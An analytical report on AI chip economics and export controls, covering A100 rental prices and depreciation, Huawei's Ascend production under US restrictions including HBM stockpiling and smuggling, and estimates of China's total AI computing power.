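The A100 still seems some way from the point where it isn't worth running. AWS charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and by September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* shows an A100 on the marketplace Vast.ai for $0.53 an hour in mid-November, though that was the lowest price listed and had doubled in a week. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March. The spot price rose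 20% over those six months, even though cloud companies offered 13% more A100s. In August the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029.

### The argument over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. A $40,000 chip costs $6,667 a year over six years, or $13,333 a year over three. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profits without changing anything in the data centre. Until 2020, Amazon, Google and Microsoft assumed their servers would last three or four years, and by 2024 all three had moved to six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

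Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks six years is far too long. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and he argues that each one cuts what the older chips can earn. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had reached a similar view in October 2025 in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, which put the chips' useful life at one to three years. That range rested partly on the anonymous architect's estimate, which Google has disowned, and partly on economics, since Nvidia's GB200 answers queries four to five times as fast as an H100. Kshirsagar worries mostly about competition. If Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on hardware that lasts three years but depreciates it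 over six, its annual charge is about $6.5 billion instead of $13 billion. Kshirsagar thinks the lower charge helps Microsoft and its partners undercut newcomers while customers are still choosing a supplier.

Nvidia answered that old chips find new buyers for less demanding work. SiliconANGLE's analysts describe the same progression, in which a chip spends two years on training, two on serving users in real time and two on batch jobs that can wait. They expect accounting schedules to shorten, but only to five years. Many of the companies they cover are also sponsors or clients of their business.

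Kshirsagar replied in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) that too few people were buying used chips to absorb everything Nvidia was selling. Rental prices seemed to confirm this. The hourly rate for an H100 had fallen from more than $8 to $2.10, and the rate for an A100 had fallen to $1.35. Kshirsagar took these rates to be barely above the cost of running the chips.

That last inference looks wrong. Zeoli puts the cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, so $1.35 was more than three times that cost. Rents have also risen since then. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers were actually paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). CoreWeave's chief executive told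 investors in August that the company's older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, Fortune (2026) reported.

So far, the evidence is against the claim that a chip has no economic life after three years. But rents have risen because of a shortage that could end. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* questions whether old chips would have done nearly as well without demand from AI coding tools. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, thinks the arrival of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation could weaken demand for old chips.

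Burry could also be partly right about profits even if chips earn money for six years. Zeoli calculated that an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would earn $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in the second, $14,700 in the third and about $12,000 in each of the next three. About half the money comes in the first two years, but companies usually charge the same depreciation every year, so a company whose chips are mostly new looks more profitable than it will later.

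This whole argument is about money. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that the accounting can be wrong even if the chip still works. If Burry is right, shareholders have overpaid for companies that own A100s, but those chips will still do as many operations per second as before.

### Electricity and rent

Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts, the H100 at 700 and the B200 at 1,000. If cooling and the rest of the server add 50% to the chip's power use, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an A100 takes 0.6 kilowatts and costs 0.6 × $0.08 = $0.048 an hour, close to Zeoli's estimate of $0.05. At its rated speed of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the chip does 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations in that hour.

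| Chip | Electricity per hour | Electricity per 10¹⁸ operations | Rent per hour | Rent per kilowatt, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | $0.048 | 2.1 cents | $1.30 | $2.17 |
| H100 (2022) | $0.084 | 1.2 cents | $2.74 | $2.61 |
| B200 (2024) | $0.12 | 0.7 cents | $8.77 | $5.85 |

The A100's rent is the middle of Zeoli's range, and the H100's is the October transaction price. The B200's is Ornn's spot price for 20 October, quoted in Tunguz's *The GPU Revenue Ladder*. These figures change quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that another index had the B200 at $9.52 by 28 November.

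Electricity is only about 4% of the A100's rental price, so its poor efficiency is a weak reason to get rid of it. The larger running cost is colocation, the charge for space, cooling and a power connection in someone else's data centre, which Zeoli puts at $0.36 an hour.

An owner with spare room should keep an A100 going as long as it rents for more than its running cost of about $0.40. If its rent keeps falling by 18% a year from the current range, it will reach that level in roughly five to seven years, when the design is 11 to 13 years old. Ornn's analysts seem to expect something similar. They estimate the price of a five-year A100 rental, which would end when the design is more than 11 years old, at 80% of the one-month rate, though nobody has to trade at that price.

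An owner who can't get more electricity has a harder choice, because every A100 occupies power that a better chip could use. Write *r* for a chip's hourly rent, *P* for the power it draws and *c* for the purchase price of the new chip spread over the hours it will work. Scrapping the old chips pays if

***r*(new) − [*P*(new) / *P*(old)] × *r*(old) > *c***

A B200 draws as much power as 2.5 A100s, so the left-hand side is $8.77 − 2.5 × $1.30 = $5.52. Suppose, for illustration, that the B200 costs $60,000 including its share of the server and network, and that customers rent it 70% of the time for five years. Ignoring interest, *c* is then $1.96 per rented hour. Electricity and colocation costs cancel because both options use the same power. The owner therefore gains about $3.50 per rented hour by scrapping the A100s, and each A100 would have to rent for more than $2.72 an hour to be worth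 keeping.

These numbers therefore support Kshirsagar's warning about data centres that are short of power. The same article claims that Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient, but by rated speed and power, a B200 does only 1.6 times as much computing per watt as an H100. The larger figure may apply to particular models and settings.

Many A100s stay in use because the formula's assumptions, that the owner can buy a B200 and has somewhere to put it, don't always hold. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that supply would remain a constraint until at least the end of the company's 2028 financial year. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* also attributes the A100's continued use to power constraints and legacy infrastructure. An A100 already has a power connection and a building that can cool it,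 and many older buildings can't handle racks of the newest chips.

More new chips would not necessarily push the A100 out of use either, because they would also lower B200 rents. If those fell below $5.21 an hour and A100 rents stayed the same, the owner would do better to keep the old chips. But scarce electricity does put pressure on owners to replace them. Jouppi and colleagues say that accelerator designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost, because power for new data centres has become so hard to get.

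### An owner with nothing better to buy

The first term of that formula doesn't apply to a rival cut off from new chips, because its only alternative to running an A100 is an empty slot. If the rival owns the building, most of the colocation charge also drops out, since that charge reflects what someone else would pay for the space. That leaves about $0.05 an hour for electricity, or $420 a year, and the rival has a reason to unplug the chip only if the chip's work is worth less than that.

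Old chips cost more to run in bulk than new chips doing the same work. A million A100s, equivalent to about 315,000 H100s, would draw 600 megawatts and use $420 million of electricity a year. In theory, about 139,000 B200s could do the same work for 210 megawatts and $146 million. The extra 390 megawatts is a serious burden for a company or a small country, but no owner would throw away a million chips to avoid it if they couldn't be replaced.

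A rival that makes some of its own chips might retire A100s to free up electricity for the new chips. It would do this only if the new chips did more useful work with the same electricity, so its total computing power would rise.

A rival could train large models on its old chips too, but it would use more electricity. Matching the rated speed of the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B would take about 52,000 A100s and 31 megawatts, compared with 17 megawatts for the H100s. The rival would actually need more than that, because the A100 has slower memory and slower links to other chips. It could train a model of that class, but its competitors would be training much larger ones by then.

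Software support is a bigger worry than the electricity bill. In August 2025 Nvidia released version 13.0 of CUDA, the toolkit programmers use to run code on its chips, without support for the V100's generation. Owners can stay on an older version, and their existing software will still run. But as AI software developers move to newer versions, a rival under blockade would have to pay its own engineers to adapt each new model to the old chips.

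### Getting more from the same chip

Better software can also make an old chip much more productive, though a count of H100-equivalents doesn't include this gain. Alpine Macro's analysts say software improvements can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. At a failure rate of 2% a year, a stock of chips takes 34 years to halve, so doubling the chips' speed makes up for 34 years of failures.

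Changes in models also help keep the A100 worth running. Ornn compared the cost of producing a million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, on a fully used A100. It was $0.28 with Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, and $0.12 with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model is larger and more capable, but it is sparse, meaning that it uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Since the rent was the same, the A100 was producing about 2.3 times as many tokens per hour with the newer model.

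On the sparse model, the A100 was even the cheapest chip Ornn compared, with the B200 at $0.15 and the H100 at $0.27. This is probably because a sparse model needs relatively little arithmetic, so its speed depends more on memory, where the A100 is less far behind. The comparison is loose, because Ornn took the A100 and H100 results from different third-party setups and estimated the A100's figure for Llama-2-70B. The costs also depend on rental prices, which would be very different in a blockaded country, even though the chips would produce about as many tokens per hour.

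It is uncertain how much more a rival could gain this way. The rival may already have the improvements made since 2020, and some newer techniques help the A100 less because it lacks the circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that the H100 introduced. The controller could also withhold Nvidia's software updates, but it would be much harder to withhold published methods or open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters anyone can download.

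## Huawei after it lost access to TSMC, 2020 to 2026

Even a rival that maintains its old chips well needs some new ones to keep its stock from shrinking. The American campaign against Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that also designs phone and AI chips, is the closest thing to a test of whether whoever controls the chip factories can withhold new chips. It was milder than a full blockade, because Huawei could still use a Chinese fab and Chinese AI developers could still get some chips from Nvidia.

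### The 2020 rule and Huawei's phones

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so companies needed a licence to send it American goods or technology. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips in Taiwan because they had too little American content for the listing to cover them.

On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department closed that gap by extending the foreign direct product rule. Export controls usually apply to goods from the country imposing them, but this rule also covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC makes its chips partly with American machines, so the rule covered them even if they never passed through the United States. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, foreign manufacturers now needed an export licence to supply Huawei with anything it had designed.

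Chips already in production could still ship until 14 September, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce issues interim final rule addressing foreign produced direct products*. That gave Huawei about 17 weeks, roughly the time a leading chip takes to get from the fab to the customer. A second rule in August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), listed more of Huawei's foreign affiliates and tightened the direct product rule again, so that suppliers also needed a licence to sell Huawei advanced chips designed by other companies.

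Huawei had been stockpiling components since 2019 and took delivery of as many chips as it could before the deadline. The most advanced was the Kirin 9000, a phone processor made with TSMC's 5 nm process. Labels such as 7 nm and 5 nm refer to generations of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors.

In the second quarter of 2020 Huawei sold more smartphones than any other company. That November it sold its budget brand, Honor, which could then buy chips again under new owners. Revenue at Huawei's consumer division fell by about half in 2021. Its stockpile of chips kept some phones on sale, but by the third quarter of 2022 Huawei had run out of its own phone processors, according to the market research firm Counterpoint.

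In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new 7 nm processor. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, traced the processor to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which had used foreign DUV machines. TSMC had been mass-producing 7 nm chips since 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. Huawei's new processor was also made with an older generation of process than the processor it had sold in 2020.

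### TSMC dies and Samsung memory

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a die from TSMC inside, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Huawei's AI chips had seemed to have moved to SMIC too. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019 and was selling the 910B by 2024. The 910C, which followed, joins two 910B dies in one package.

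*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that TSMC made more than 2.9 million of Huawei's AI chip dies. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) summarises a lower estimate of just over 2 million from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

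Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it got most of that legally. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied altogether. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million chips. The 7 million that Samsung shipped in the last month were enough for 875,000, more than Huawei produced in the whole of 2025.

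A second teardown, in October 2025, found parts from both stockpiles in Huawei's 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that multiple samples contained TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had examined a year earlier and that it had since halted production.

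SMIC's contribution by then is hard to tell. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Together, those chips contain 2 to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC's 2.9 million.

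McGuire, who studies technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has less processing power than the 910C. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few 910-series dies or none, and that Huawei had to settle for a weaker design when it could no longer use TSMC's dies. Patel and colleagues think SMIC was already making them in large numbers, with enough capacity for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025. Either way, Ascend output up to 2025 is poor evidence of what China could make on its own.

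### The forecast that memory would throttle output

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that Huawei was now short of memory rather than logic dies. SMIC had overcome its early troubles, and they expected it to make enough dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. But Huawei would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2025 and then depend on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which had shipped very little HBM. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Without smuggling, they expected Ascend production to fall by almost two-thirds.

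They found support in China's trade negotiations with the United States, where Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

Other estimates were higher. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. McGuire's middle case was 1 million chips, and the high case was 2 million.

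Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, nearly twice the 2025 total and at least five times what Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support. Nobody outside Huawei has a full count, and Epoch AI made its estimate by modelling each source of memory separately. The estimate is close to the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Huawei's public statements also suggest that deliveries continued. In September 2025 it said it had deployed more than 300 of its supernodes, systems that link up to 384 910Cs. A year later the number was more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each additional system had all 384 chips, together they used about 270,000.

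| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

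The unit counts and the total of 880,000 H100e come from Epoch AI. The other figures in the last column are based on Huawei's specifications, by which a 950 is equivalent to about half an H100 and a 910C to about four-fifths.

Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. The match is partly luck, because the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model carries only 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 128 for a 910C. CXMT and XMC therefore supplied Huawei with somewhat less memory than the forecast implied.

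Their forecast underestimated the alternatives to Chinese HBM. They dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading language models, yet half of Huawei's 2026 chips use it. They also expected the foreign stockpile to run out about a year too early. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough Samsung memory for 280,000 more 910Cs, and that it would have used another 150,000 chips' worth of the stockpile without the memory smuggled during 2025.

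The forecast looks better when output is measured in computing power rather than number of chips. If a 910B is worth half a 910C, Huawei produced roughly 575,000 H100e in 2025, and its computing output rose by about half in 2026 while the number of chips nearly doubled. Without stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, Huawei would have produced about 500,000 H100e in 2026, slightly less than the year before.

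### Redesigning the chip around what was available

Huawei's deputy chairman presented the two versions of the 950 in September 2025. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) admitted that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time, and said Huawei would therefore have to build computing power from the processes it could get.

The 950DT and 950PR have the same logic dies but different memory. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of HBM, delivering up to 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes at only 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Xu called the 950PR's memory a low-cost type of HBM that Huawei designed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. In an image said to show the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

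This works because a language model processes a request in two stages. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once. The chip can use each number it fetches from memory for many words of the prompt, so speed depends mostly on how fast it does arithmetic. The second, decode, generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read much of the model from memory again, so a 950PR could be as much as 2.5 times slower than a 950DT at this stage. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and saves its scarce HBM for chips that do decode and training.

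It also made the logic dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die, the yield, or share of dies that work, is approximately

**yield = exp(−*D* · *A*)**

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, which implies a *D* of 0.0026. The yield would then be 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die, close to the 20% that CSIS's sources reported for SMIC, and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die. About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get 3.3 times as many good ones. Each has about two-thirds of the computing power of the larger die, so a wafer would produce roughly twice as much computing power.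 McGuire is right that the new chip is weaker, but a company short of good dies could sensibly choose to make it that way.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking many of them. Its supernode has 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the next version will connect up to 8,192. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. With 8,192 chips, though, the network can't carry traffic between all of them at full speed, so performance depends on software that keeps most communication between neighbouring chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reports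 that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for all 950DTs in 2026.

### The shortage in late 2026

By September 2026 Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000) for an Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months before. At that price, Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000, does almost six times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT. The ratio would be 3.4 at the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed for the 950DT. Older Ascend chips also became more expensive, as A100s did on the rental market. The price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

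Huawei is nonetheless bringing out new designs sooner than it had promised. Xu had scheduled the Ascend 960, with twice the computing power of the 950, for the end of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT, the version for decode and training, will now come out in the first quarter of 2027. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that the company admitted in the same presentation that supply could not keep up with demand.

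The 960DT may depend on foreign memory even more than its predecessor does. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Huawei has told some customers the chip will run largely on HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both manufacturers say they comply with the export rules.

One smuggling route exploits an American rule that bans exports of HBM by itself but judges a finished package by the power of its processor. Smugglers have packaging firms attach HBM to processors too weak for data centres, then ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp during removal. This account comes mostly from anonymous dealers and includes no volumes, so although it is good evidence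 that smuggling happens, we can't infer much about the scale from it.

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate, which it calls highly speculative, that memory smuggled in 2026 accounts for 80,000 chips. Epoch AI took the unusual revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory and converted it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. If the broker's unit is one stack of 24 to 36 gigabytes, $4,000 works out to between $110 and $170 per gigabyte. The distributors may charge far less than the last dealer in the chain, but if their prices were close to the broker's, the same revenue would represent much less memory.

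The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027, with a connection twice as wide as that of the current HBM4 standard. The design won't relieve a shortage until someone can manufacture it in volume.

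### Projections to 2030

Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026 is less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Nvidia sells about four times as many chips, and each provides almost seven times as much computing power on average.

To estimate what Huawei could sustain, Epoch AI also calculated its output with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR's ordinary memory. On that basis, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is nearly 200-fold. It has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

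73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028 CXMT should be devoting 100,000 wafers a month to HBM, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia would then have only 11 times as much memory as Huawei. But its chips will have improved faster, so it would get 9 times as much from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

Using Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. That would be about eight times Huawei's output on Chinese HBM two years earlier. By 2028, SMIC's inability to print denser transistors would explain almost as much of the gap with Nvidia as memory would, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese lithography machines to solve the transistor problem before 2030.

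Epoch AI offers a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese companies process 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This projection is much less certain than the others because it relies on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. Epoch AI assumed that each generation would double the last.

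Smuggling HBM on a huge scale would also raise Huawei's output. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, it would produce about 11 million H100e that year. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost around $300 billion or more.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two or more layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Phone chips have started to use a partial version, and the first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they run hotter and both layers have to work. Under Epoch AI's yield assumptions, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips built from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028,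 on a much denser process.

### What six years of denial did to output

Stockpiles delayed the effect of both cutoffs by about two years. Huawei ran out of phone processors two years after the September 2020 deadline, and Epoch AI expects the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stockpiled before the December 2024 controls to run out in 2026. The United States had announced both cutoffs in advance. If the HBM rule had taken effect on 2 December 2024, it would have kept more than half of the 13 million stacks out of China.

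Export controls also had to change as Huawei's shortage moved from one part to another. The 2020 rule covered logic dies. Once Huawei had dies from TSMC and then from SMIC, memory became scarce, and Huawei switched half of its production to a chip that needed no HBM. A government that controlled only fabs or only HBM would have missed this shift. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC in 2025, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity free for Ascend chips.

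The controls reduced Huawei's output substantially. If Patel and colleagues are right that SMIC could have supplied dies for 5 million 910Cs in 2026, unlimited HBM would have let Huawei make about 4 million H100e, more than four times what it made. McGuire's doubts about SMIC suggest that the loss from the HBM controls is smaller, but SMIC's difficulties are partly a result of controls on chipmaking machines. The controls also made Huawei's chips worse. A 950DT has about half the rated 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia released four years earlier.

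None of this brought Huawei near the point where its stock of Ascends would shrink. The chips it made from 2024 to 2026 total roughly 1.7 million H100e. Even if 5% of them failed every year, the pessimistic rate, Huawei could replace them by making 85,000 H100e a year. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM alone provide 120,000, and the 950PRs add 380,000. To push production below the replacement level, a controller would have to reduce what SMIC and CXMT can make, and both companies still depend on foreign machines.

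## Nvidia chips in China: licensed sales, smuggling, rental and repair

Only about half of the AI computing power in China comes from chips designed by Chinese companies. Nearly all the rest comes from Nvidia chips, even though the United States has restricted Nvidia's sales there since 2022. Nvidia redesigned some chips to fit the rules, the US government relaxed the rules for others, and smugglers brought in more. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad.

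### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed public estimate. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, added up the chips China could have obtained through every route by the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 450,000 | 190,000–1.3 million |
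| Chips designed in China | 900,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| **Inside China** | **1.8 million** | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The figures for legal and Chinese-designed chips are based mostly on sales data and company reports. For smuggling and rental, Zakaria ran simulations that gave each unknown quantity a plausible range, drew random values many thousands of times and recorded the spread of the totals. New evidence can change these estimates considerably. After American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips to China, Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

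Wear-out matters only for the 1.8 million H100e inside China. Foreign cloud companies run the other million and could cut off their Chinese customers immediately.

Zakaria acknowledges that the estimate doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out. As with the worldwide total, this omission makes little difference so far. Even if every chip China bought before the 2022 controls had failed, the estimate would fall by only about 63,000 H100e, or 3.5% of the total inside the country.

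A colleague, Nick Corvino, started from the work that Chinese chips do and reached the same total. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Corvino estimated that answering users' requests keeps 237,000 H100e running around the clock. If chips assigned to this work are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them. Training needs another 128,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are working at any moment:

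237,000 / 0.55 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000

558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The agreement between the two analysts is weaker evidence than it looks, although they didn't compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino considers 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. About 271,000 H100e are working at an average moment, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million.

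Two other figures support the estimate of 1.8 million inside China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million, but the estimate relies on much of the same data as Zakaria's. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI computing capacity as 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

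### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 controls limited a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on the A100 and H100, left their arithmetic speed roughly unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the US banned those too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, using 2.8 million chip-hours.

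The October 2023 rules restricted arithmetic speed much more tightly, so Nvidia built the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but plenty of memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. They add only 224,000 H100e to the count, a figure that badly understates their value for inference. Zakaria thinks an H20 may serve users better than an H100.

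*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024. These chips kept Chinese developers on Nvidia hardware. The paper also found that developers trained over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

In April 2025, Washington began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but that summer it agreed to allow sales. According to Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, the government required a 15% share of the revenue in return. Beijing then began restricting H20 imports.

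Nvidia is now selling another compliant product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) says ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The cards may not all be delivered, and each is less powerful than an H200. But if each had even a tenth of an H100's computing power (an illustrative figure), 3 million would add 300,000 H100e, more than all the H20s did.

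### Smuggling

The standard estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The median is 140,000 chips, and the range is from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report models two methods. Shell companies can buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. Smugglers can also set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk for its data centres and re-export some of them. Some smugglers relabelled shipments as tea or toys. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers advertised a total of around 100,000 H100s, although they may well have exaggerated.

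Zakaria's estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. By then smugglers could get better chips, because Nvidia was shipping its B200 in volume, and the interruption to H20 sales gave buyers more reason to pay for smuggled chips.

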